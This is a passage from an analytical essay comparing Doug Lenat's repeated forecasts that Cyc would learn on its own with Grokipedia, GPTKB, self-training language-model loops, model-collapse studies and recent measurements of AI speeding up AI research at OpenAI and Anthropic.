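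A more recent comparison suggests that the pattern of sources has lasted. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) added a check of 200 articles on core subjects, collected in September 2026. Academic and news sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's, and Grokipedia had fewer citations per thousand words. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found that Grokipedia relied more on academic sources, but they looked at the hundred most-cited websites across the whole encyclopedia. They also found that Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources in total, which is easier to reconcile with the lower citation rate because its articles are much longer.

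These studies show that much of Grokipedia's knowledge came from Wikipedia's volunteers, and that Grok chooses sources for the rest less carefully than they do. They don't show how many of Grokipedia's statements are true, because a weak source can be right and a model can misreport a good one.

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) described how corrections worked in Grokipedia's first weeks. A registered user proposed a change, and a language model accepted or rejected it and gave reasons. On Wikipedia, users can change the text directly, and others can reverse their edits. Grokipedia therefore depended on people to notice mistakes, while the model decided which corrections to accept.

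In November 2025, Wikipedia's editors concentrated on articles in the news, such as the one on Dick Cheney, who had just died. Grokipedia's users paid relatively little attention to those pages and focused more on Musk and his companies, Hitler, Putin, COVID-19 and climate change. This difference may not last, because a new site may attract unusual users. But if few people report what has changed in the world, the model has to detect the changes without their help, and Hadad and colleagues did not test how well it does that.

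### Has the forecast come true by another route?

A defender of Lenat has a good case that today's large knowledge bases grow without people. GPT-5.1 learned from ordinary text, as Lenat had hoped programs would, and three researchers turned part of what it had learned into 38.4 million triples for about $7,000. Cyc's 30 million rules took 2,000 person-years. Even checking every triple at Cycorp's best speed, six seconds each, would take reviewers only about 32 person-years.

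The model also did more than reproduce an existing knowledge base. In a sample of 1,000 things that GPTKB 2.0 describes, 36.8 per cent were missing from Wikidata, and checkers confirmed that about nine in ten of those exist. West and colleagues had obtained common-sense statements from GPT-3 that judges accepted more often than human-written ones. On this view, it hardly matters that the knowledge is stored in a neural network and not in CycL.

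The comparison with Cyc somewhat overstates GPTKB's advantage. A triple usually contains much less information than a rule, and an obscure date takes longer than six seconds to check. GPTKB 2.0 also has thousands of oddly specific relations, such as "distanceToDresden". But the gap in cost is too wide for these adjustments to close. Machine reading has passed crossover for simple facts, and probably for some kinds of common sense.

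GPTKB does not grow the way Lenat predicted, because the facts it stores don't help the language model learn more. Lenat expected the contents of the knowledge base to help it read the next page, and what it learned there to help with the page after that. In GPTKB, the language model had finished learning before the program stored its first triple. If somebody deleted all 38.4 million triples, GPT-5.1 would be no worse at anything, and the program could get much the same facts out of it again. The objection that language models only repeat what people wrote is weaker, because Cyc would also have done that if it had learned to read an encyclopedia, and Lenat would rightly have called that a success.

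This reply seems right about the forecast as Lenat made it, because the knowledge bases that language models fill result from the models' learning rather than cause it. The reply would be weaker if a company trained its next model on such a knowledge base and the model then learned things that the original text could not have taught it. GPTKB's builders have not tried this, and they say their purpose is to study what models believe.

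GPTKB 2.0 came closer to unattended growth than NELL did, since nobody corrected it during its 70 days of growth. But if the human-checked sample is typical, about 770,000 of its triples are false, and they have no references that would help a reader find them. If a conclusion depended on five independent triples, all five would be true only about 75 per cent of the time. The only sample was drawn from the whole base, so it can't show whether the last triples added were as accurate as the first.

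Grokipedia is the better place to look for continued growth, because it can change every day without a person's approval. Independent judges could test it by checking a random sample of its newest changes each month and withholding their verdicts from xAI until the end of the year.

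## Why did informed people keep expecting the turning point?

No outside judges ever published a test of that kind for Cyc, which helps to explain how its builders could expect a turning point for three decades. Most other AI researchers did not share the expectation. In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Ernest Davis, a New York University computer scientist who works on common-sense reasoning himself, reported that the field on the whole regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". He had found this opinion even among specialists in representing knowledge. Lenat, his senior colleagues and a few sympathetic outsiders such as Marvin Minsky remained hopeful. They knew a great deal about AI, and some of them knew Cyc much better than its critics did.

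### A threshold visible only from the far side

A knowledge base that is still too small to learn on its own looks the same as one that couldn't do so at any size, because in both cases people are still entering the knowledge by hand. After each missed date, Lenat could reasonably say that Cyc was still too small.

Suppose an observer starts with a probability p that the threshold exists and thinks that, if it does, it lies between 1 million and 100 million assertions, with equal probability for each doubling. Cyc's growth to about 30 million assertions without learning on its own would rule out about 74 per cent of that range, measured in doublings. The observer's probability that the threshold exists should then fall to 0.26p / (1 − p + 0.26p).

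| Belief at the start | Belief at 30 million assertions |
|---|---|
| 90% | 70% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 15% | 4% |

The last row starts from the middle of the range of odds that Lenat remembered giving the project in 1983. An enthusiast who started at 90 per cent could reason correctly and still be fairly confident after forty years. If he thought the threshold might be as high as a billion, he would be 82 per cent confident.

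But the calculation uses only the size of the knowledge base. Measuring how much unfamiliar text Cyc could read each year would have given believers and doubters better evidence, well before any threshold. The 1985 plan included a similar measure, the number of new common-sense entries that each encyclopedia article required. If that number had fallen as far as the team hoped, outsiders would have had a good reason to take the later forecasts seriously. In 2015 Davis and Marcus observed that the project seemed to have silently abandoned the goal of encoding 400 articles. They allowed that this might have been wise, but asked how close Cyc had come to that goal after 30 years.

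Cyc's builders instead reported the number of assertions. That number rises as staff add more, whether or not the program gets better at reading, so it mostly measures the staff's effort.

Davis and Marcus also gave a reason why a good project might look bad for a long time. A robot waiter, for example, should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it. Hardly any text mentions this and the robot will hardly ever need to know it, but there are a vast number of equally rare cases. A program that knows a few of them is not much more useful than one that knows none, so most of the benefit may come only when the work is nearly complete. This is a fair defence of patience, but the rare cases are also a problem for the pump, because a program meets the common cases first. Davis and Marcus described the usual result in AI as quick progress to a mediocre level followed by slower and slower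 improvement, which is the reverse of what Lenat had predicted.

### What outsiders could check

By 2015 an outsider could download OpenCyc, which had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, mostly about which categories belong to which. Researchers could also license a version with five million facts. Neither showed how much of Cyc's full knowledge base covered common sense and how much covered terrorism or medical records. Davis and Marcus complained that Cyc's team had published "astonishingly little" in its first 15 years and not much more since. Several organisations had evaluated Cyc privately, but none published the results.

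Cyc was also hard to test, for reasons that had little to do with secrecy. Judges can score a translation program's translations, but Cyc had no particular task to score. Judges could test NELL by sampling its recent beliefs and counting the false ones. Davis expected such a check to show very little about Cyc, because people had written its assertions and nearly all of them were presumably true. It was harder to measure how much of common sense Cyc covered, because nobody has a list of it to compare Cyc with. Newcomers also found the system so difficult to use that a fair test would have required help from Cycorp.

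Davis nevertheless thought an evaluation was feasible. He guessed that it would need four or five experts for several months each, perhaps as many consultants for less time, and a couple of months from someone at Cycorp. Even allowing for the papers he wanted Cycorp to write, this is tiny beside the 2,000 person-years that went into the knowledge base. He also suggested a demonstration that seemed to suit Cyc well, ruling out impossible readings of a text or impossible suggestions from Google Translate. If Cycorp disliked that task, it could choose its own, as IBM had done when it built Watson to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

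Lenat stayed out of such contests because he held that there are too many ways to solve a simple problem, so success on one is little evidence of intelligence. He also argued that about six person-months of work produces a program with almost no knowledge that is good enough for a paper or a thesis, and about ten person-years produces an expert system that somebody will buy. More work on either tends to make it unwieldy, so other researchers stop there. In his view, only researchers willing to go without rewards for a very long time can get to something better.

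This is a shrewd description of academic incentives. It also implies that Cyc should look unimpressive beside its rivals for most of its life, but Cyc would look the same if there were no better result to reach. Lenat and Feigenbaum had set a stricter standard when they wrote of AI programs, "Progress depends on these experiments being able to falsify our hypotheses." It is hard to name a result from the 1990s or 2000s that Lenat would have accepted as falsifying his own hypotheses.

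Commercial secrecy made the problem worse. In an obituary of Lenat, Marcus wrote that Cyc's biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary. He judged Cyc more kindly than the field did, considering it neither a success nor a failure, and quoted Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose research group had used Cyc's representations for decades. During Lenat's last year, he and Marcus drafted nearly 40,000 words on why Cyc had worked when it did, why it had failed when it did, and what Lenat wished he had done differently. Lenat fell ill before they could finish. We would probably learn more about the forecasts from that draft than from anything Cycorp has published.

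### Who paid, and who stayed

Cyc got its first ten years of support largely because Americans were worried about Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers designed for logical reasoning. American computer and electronics companies responded by pooling research money in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and chose Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency, to run it. The consortium could support a decade of work that promised no quick papers or products, and probably no other kind of sponsor would have let Lenat attempt Cyc.

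A ten-year plan also creates a natural date to expect success, and Lenat's first date for the turning point seems to have come from the length of the project. He put it at the end of the planned decade, in 1994, and never published a measurement of Cyc's learning that supported that date over 2004.

After Cycorp became a separate company in 1995, it relied on contracts for its income. Lenat said in 2005 that about half its revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from companies, mostly for helping people search several databases with one query. He estimated that perhaps half the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. These customers could be satisfied with a program that did not learn on its own.

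Davis thought Cycorp's customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid its bills for 30 years, but he found this hard to interpret without knowing how they used Cyc. Marcus felt critics gave the company too little credit for surviving. He contrasted it with Babylon Health, a medical AI company once valued at about $2 billion, which had just gone bankrupt after ten years. Cycorp's survival is decent evidence that Cyc was useful. It also meant that no investor ever forced a decision about whether the turning point was coming, as might have happened at a company that depended on the turning point.

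All of this could have happened even if everyone was sincere. Suppose a hundred well-informed researchers estimate a project's chance of success, and their estimates scatter around the true figure. The few who give up their careers to join it will mostly be those with high estimates. The average can rise again when doubters leave. If five employees think the chance is 60 per cent and five think it is 20 per cent, the average is 40. If three of the doubters resign, the average rises to 49, although nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has come in.

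Lenat fits this account only in part. He remembered giving Cyc low odds of success at the start, and an unlikely project can still be worth trying if the potential benefit is large enough. It is harder to explain why he later considered Cyc nearly finished when it still wasn't learning.

In anonymous comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, people who claimed to be former Cycorp employees described colleagues hand-coding answers late at night to make a demonstration work. They said Lenat then took the results for general reasoning. One commenter wrote that a layer of staff kept management from seeing this work. If that is true, Lenat's confidence rested on demonstrations that his own staff had made misleading. This is weak evidence, because nobody has confirmed who wrote the comments, people who post about a former employer may not be typical of its staff, and each commenter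 would have seen only some of the projects. The commenters also credited Cycorp with solving hard problems in large-scale inference, which suggests that they weren't writing only out of resentment.

### How well have other people forecast AI?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, including 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Lenat usually put the turning point five or ten years away, so he took a bigger risk of being proved wrong than most forecasters.

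Armstrong and Sotala also misread a spreadsheet column, which led them to report that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's. The column recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, pointed this out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). Armstrong and Sotala agreed, but people still repeat the finding. The collection was not a random sample of opinion either, since it contained predictions that people had published and others had later found.

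The same paper is more useful where it draws on psychological research into when experts deserve trust. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Lenat had that kind of experience with representing knowledge, where a bad assertion would produce a silly conclusion within days, but not with knowledge bases that begin to learn, because nobody had ever seen one do it. His skill at representing knowledge may have made him and those who listened to him too confident in his forecasts about learning.

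Muehlhauser (2016) read histories of the field and original sources, instead of counting predictions, for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a report written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and about 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate even that early optimism. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems. If he is right, Lenat was unusual for his time in expecting so much more, and his forecasts are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

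Newer studies can compare forecasts with results because the forecasts are about particular tests. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a contest in which paid forecasters predicted how well AI systems would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The best score when they began was about 7 per cent. Their median forecast was 12.7 per cent, and the result was 50.3 per cent.

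*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a similar error. In 2022 the institute asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. Both studies cover only a few questions over short periods, and AI may have improved unusually fast at mathematics. Still, they are better evidence about forecasting skill than old quotations, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance and kept every answer.

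### Sceptics who were wrong

Sceptics about machine learning also have a poor record. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert judged intuitively that neural networks with several layers would be as limited as those with one, although they invited others to prove or refute this. Networks with many layers now underlie nearly all of machine learning. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of its day, told WIRED in 2014 that a machine might need another ten years to beat the top human players, though he said he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, less than two years later.

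Davis and Marcus illustrated the limits of statistics with Google Translate. It translated "The electrician is working" into German correctly, but when they described the electrician as the one who came to fix the telephone, it used the verb for a machine functioning properly. They concluded that nobody should expect fully reliable results without a deep understanding of the text. They may still be right about full reliability. But the next year Google began replacing the system with a neural network that takes the whole sentence into account, and a few words between subject and verb became much less of an obstacle.

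Lenat was also wrong to maintain that statistics about words could never settle whether "they" meant the police or the demonstrators in a sentence that mentioned both. His scepticism about Cyc's rivals and his optimism about Cyc both followed from his belief that a program can't learn much until it already knows a great deal.

The two forecasts fared very differently, however. Hector Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012, and anyone with a program could try it. Within seven years, programs had scored well enough to prove the sceptics wrong about the test, and Davis and Marcus later helped write the paper announcing its defeat. Nobody devised a comparable test for the claim that Cyc was about to learn by itself.

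### One project is a small sample

Cyc's repeated missed dates are good evidence about Lenat's judgement of dates, but much weaker evidence about what other large knowledge bases could do. Only four of the dozen forecasts collected earlier were that machine learning or reading would take over much of the work. All four concerned the same program and rested on the same theory, so their misses are not separate failures of the idea. By a standard formula, n forecasts whose errors have an average correlation r with each other are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.8, which is only a guess but doesn't seem high for one man's statements about one project, the four forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

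Cyc is also hard to generalize from, because people remember it for its bold claims and long failure. When a forecast comes true, people soon take the result for granted, and hardly anyone writes a history of the prediction. People can also misremember the failed forecasts. One of the most quoted is Minsky's supposed statement to *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied having said it.

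A record of failed early forecasts can be misleading, as it was for neural networks. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a simple network invented by Frank Rosenblatt, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see and write. No such machine appeared for decades. Someone judging neural networks in 1990 by their early forecasts would have had good reason to dismiss them, yet they eventually did learn from ordinary text.

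## Do current claims of self-improving AI rest on the same reasoning?

Some of the people who build neural networks now make a forecast much like Lenat's. They expect AI systems to take over most of the work of making better AI systems, which they call recursive self-improvement. The name covers two claims that need different evidence. One is that a model can get better by training on material it generated, so that people no longer have to supply it. The other is that AI tools now speed up the research that leads to the next model, which could be true even if people still made every important decision.

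### Practising on home-made problems

In self-training, a model generates problems and tries to answer them, something checks the answers, and the training software makes the successful answers more likely. The process then repeats with the improved model. This worked very well in board games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and became stronger than any human Go player by playing against itself. The rules of Go determined who had won each game, but there are no such rules for deciding whether an English sentence is true, so researchers looked for problems whose answers a computer could check.

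*Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a model that generates its own problems about short computer programs. One program might double a number and add 1, so that an input of 3 gives 7. The model has to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code to determine the right answer and to identify programs that crash or give different results on different runs.

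The same model proposes the problems and solves them. If the solver gets a problem right in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that impossible problems earn nothing. A problem the solver gets right one time in four earns 0.75, and one it always gets right earns 0. The proposer therefore learns to set problems that are hard but possible, and the problems get harder as the solver improves.

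A model with 7 billion adjustable settings raised its average on standard coding and mathematics tests from about 40 to 50 per cent this way, without practising on any problem written by a person. Its mathematics score rose by 15 points, though it had practised only on programs. Larger models gained more, which fits Lenat's rule that the more you know, the more you can learn. But the "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the practice problems. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before the loop began, and people chose the three kinds of problem.

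Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used no interpreter in *R-Zero*. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another copy, the solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer is treated as correct, and the challenger's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers match it. The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 48.1 per cent in the first round, then to 48.4 in the second and 49.1 in the third, so about five sixths of the gain came in the first round.

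One likely reason is that the marking became less accurate. As the questions became harder, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79 to 63 per cent. NELL had the same problem when its components agreed that persistent cookies were baked goods. Both systems used agreement to judge correctness, and it was less reliable on the harder material that came later.

SEAL, an MIT system described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), is the closest experiment to what Lenat wanted from reading. SEAL reads a passage and writes its own study notes, such as a list of the passage's implications. It then trains on the notes and answers questions without access to the passage. With training on the passage alone, it answered about 33.5 per cent of questions correctly. After SEAL had learned which kinds of notes helped, it reached 47 per cent on new passages, slightly better than with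 notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

SEAL got better at learning from text by practising on text, which Cycorp never showed for Cyc. But its reward depended on questions people wrote about each passage. SEAL also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned later ones. Cyc didn't have this problem, because an assertion stays in a knowledge base until somebody removes it.

SEAL's other test used ARC, a collection of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The model chose how to train itself for each puzzle, making five attempts at each of eight puzzles. After it had practised choosing, 29 of the 40 attempts (72.5 per cent) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 (20 per cent) before. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve if somebody chose the best training settings for it, so the result is weak evidence about puzzles in general.

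SEAL could not rewrite its own learning method either. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a program could in principle change itself with arbitrary code, whereas SEAL only fills in a fixed template to produce training data and a few settings. EURISKO had more freedom, but its changes to its own control code always produced bugs.

Most of the 2026 successors try to extend the loop to fields where answers are harder to check. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies it to images. One copy of the model generates a visual problem, another writes code to draw it, and a third reasons about the drawing, so nobody has to supply images. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the loop to programs that answer questions by searching. It notes that earlier systems of this type often did badly on open-ended factual questions because their data lacked variety. It reports that its own system,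 which uses a search tool, matches or outperforms strong systems trained on human-written questions. Doing without those questions saves labour, but the search tool also gives the model more human writing to learn from.

*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. This is a natural step for essays or advice, which no code interpreter can grade, but a judge built from a similar model may share the solver's mistakes. The systems have done best where a machine can easily check the answer, which gives them a reliable verifier. Cyc's web searches likewise did best on founding dates, which were easy to check.

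### What happens when models learn from models

Training a model on unchecked model output can make it worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. They prompted each model with a passage about medieval churches, and by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

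When models train on text generated by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose an expression appears in one sentence in a thousand, and a model generates a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the expression. If so, the successor has no example to learn from, and the expression is unlikely to come back. Each generation can lose more material this way, and the text becomes more uniform.

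The outcome changes if people keep the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the human text in every round, the models deteriorated only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding the new data to it. For a simple statistical model, they could work out the effect exactly. If E is the error after training once on real data, the error after n rounds is

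- nE when each round replaces the data
- at most E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) when each round adds to it.

After ten rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and addition by at most 1.55. However many rounds follow, addition never multiplies the error by more than about 1.64. The paper's experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

This removes one objection to self-training, since companies won't delete the human text they already have. It shows only that a model need not decay, not that it will improve. The calculation also assumes that errors are random and so partly cancel out. NELL kept its hand-written examples throughout and still drifted, because its errors were all biased in the same direction. To correct such errors, a system needs a check that doesn't depend on what it has already learned.

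### New abilities or better aim?

Even with a perfect check, training can reward a model only for answers it produces. Reinforcement learning, the usual method of training on checked answers, might therefore just make a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also worked on *Absolute Zero*, tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If the original model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, it has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training may raise the 2 per cent to 60, which greatly helps anyone who wants one good answer, but the original model could already find the solution.

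Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models usually caught up and passed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. Training had made the models favor the approaches that worked most often and lose some of the others. If this always happened, the gains from self-training would level off once a model could reliably do everything it could already do occasionally.

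*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model regularly solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The amount and variety of training seem to matter, but the training relied on a large stock of problems with known answers or automatic checks.

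The distinction also matters less when success was very unlikely before training. If a model would find a proof only once in a billion attempts, training that makes it likely to find the proof has, for practical purposes, added an ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, said that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that three years later one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same thing to happen there.

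### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI risk, published a note that distinguishes three meanings of "recursive self-improvement." Its two authors also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Some people use the phrase for any help that AI gives to AI development. Others reserve it for development without people, or for feedback strong enough to make growth speed up by itself. These three meanings correspond fairly well to crossover, unattended growth and self-sustaining growth. As with Cyc, evidence for the weakest claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the strongest.

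OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research staff now used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. The figure measures how much work people hand over. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that it doesn't mean the agents replaced three researchers for each one who stayed.

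OpenAI acknowledged that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, with success judged by an automatic classifier. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company also had much more computing power. OpenAI concluded that research was speeding up meaningfully but did not say by how much.

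Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on its AI research. If the trend held, its model Claude would be leading that research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of the year. The forecast relies on the company's own figures and assumes that the remaining parts of research will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

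Companies' own measurements have gone wrong before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about the danger from automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found the conclusion inadequately supported, partly because Anthropic relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. METR had reason to distrust such surveys. In a 2025 experiment, programmers using that year's tools thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

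Measuring output has a different problem, which is that a line of AI-written code may be worth less than a line from a person. Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code as before, and in July METR (2026) calculated what that might mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their total output depends equally on code and everything else, then eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. But if the new code is twice as wordy, the real increase in code is fourfold, and research output only doubles.

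Until November, the firmest estimates put the overall pace at less than double what it had been. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, found no sustained twofold acceleration. It estimated at least 1.5 times the earlier pace, according to Mowshowitz. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, estimated 1.7 times.

METR published the best evidence so far on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. It estimated that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the increase was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from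 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If we split the increase in that proportion, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included new models that Anthropic had trained but not released. Outsiders who looked only at public models could reasonably have missed the acceleration. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations about the figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

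Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People may have found this new method of making models without much help from AI. METR likewise thought other causes played a large part in late 2025. Its 80 per cent figure applies to October 2026 and depends on evidence that the public can't see.

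Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

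In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the company as a whole could have gained much less. If AI made half of a project go 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the other half, the whole project would go only 1.85 times as fast.

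### Does the speed-up feed itself?

Doubling the pace once is very different from a process in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months of research, and the one after it requires 50 per cent more work because the easiest ideas are gone. If the new models make research 1.3 times as fast, the next generation takes almost 14 months, so progress slows down even though AI has helped a great deal. If they make research 1.6 times as fast, the next generation takes a little over 11 months, and the one after that takes between 10 and 11 if the same figures apply again. This resembles the multiplier b for knowledge bases, with the difficulty of new ideas added.

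Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The METR note on the economics of self-improvement said that the most uncertain quantity was how much improved models speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and it called its estimates very loose. It said the acceleration could fizzle out for lack of data, computing power or experiments, but it found none of these arguments overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

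The technology writer Ramez Naam made the most specific sceptical estimate in September. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relied on OpenAI's figures for short research tasks and on evidence of diminishing returns, and said he could well be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from the economics, according to Noahpinion. Progress has sped up, but each step costs more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

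Naam had also argued that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's November report weakens that point considerably, but not his main one, because a weak loop can double the pace of progress without increasing it further. METR foresaw no serious bottleneck over the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident, having changed its mind several times as Anthropic supplied more information.

The agents may also have made only the easy improvements so far. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Critics say such agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, their early gains are weak evidence that they can make harder improvements, and NELL's early precision also didn't last. But the comparison with NELL works less well if later agents are more capable, and models have been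 improving much faster than NELL's methods did.

A company could test whether the gain to research from better AI is growing or shrinking. It would randomly assign research projects to teams using either its newest model or last year's, with the same computing power for each, and repeat the comparison with each new model. This would slow some of the research, which may be why no company has published such an experiment.

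### Five comparisons with Cyc

The table compares these claims with the forecast that Cyc would begin to learn on its own.

| | Cyc | Self-training | AI-assisted AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress measured before the turning point | Mostly the number of assertions | Test scores after each round | Benchmark scores of successive models |
| Verifier independent of the learner | Cyc's staff | Interpreters and answer keys; elsewhere often the model itself | Benchmarks and experiments; people judge the ideas |
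| Human labour per unit of gain | No clear fall | Very low per practice problem | Probably falling, but not well measured |
| Gains that feed further gains | Never demonstrated | For a few rounds, then less | Probably some; nobody knows if enough |
| Dated test that could fail | Dates without an agreed test | Repeatable tests without a date | OpenAI's target for March 2028 |

The strongest reason to treat today's forecasts differently from Lenat's is measured progress. Cyc's builders mostly reported its size, whereas AI models have measurably improved at tasks that matter to the forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Models' scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. Lenat needed roughly this kind of evidence of improvement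 over time, and the 1985 plan had a good idea of how to measure it.

The companies still publish many figures that mainly track how much people use the tools, such as agent-workdays, lines of code and spending per researcher. These go up with use whether or not research goes faster, much like Cyc's count of assertions. OpenAI acknowledges that such figures are easy to gather and hard to interpret. A reader can't easily tell from them whether the company is close to automating research or just uses its own product heavily.

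An independent verifier also makes a large difference, but only in some fields. Running a Python program can show that its output is wrong, however confident the model was. Cyc had no such check for the claim that a bronze statue survives melting. AI research has partial verifiers, because an experiment can show that a new training method lowers the error. It is much harder to check whether a research direction is worth a year's work, and OpenAI's researchers still make those decisions. The worry is that progress will be fast only where a machine can check the answer, and that benchmarks will mostly cover those tasks.

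Human labour is hard to compare across these systems. *Absolute Zero* needed no one to write practice problems, so the labour per problem was close to zero, whereas Cyc's staff spent minutes on each assertion. But much of the labour had already gone into the human text used to train the base model, and nobody counts that. In AI companies, twice the progress with the same staff would halve the labour per unit of progress. If the staff or their computing budget also grows, the saving is smaller, and the rising costs described by Garicano and Imas suggest that money may be replacing some of the labour.

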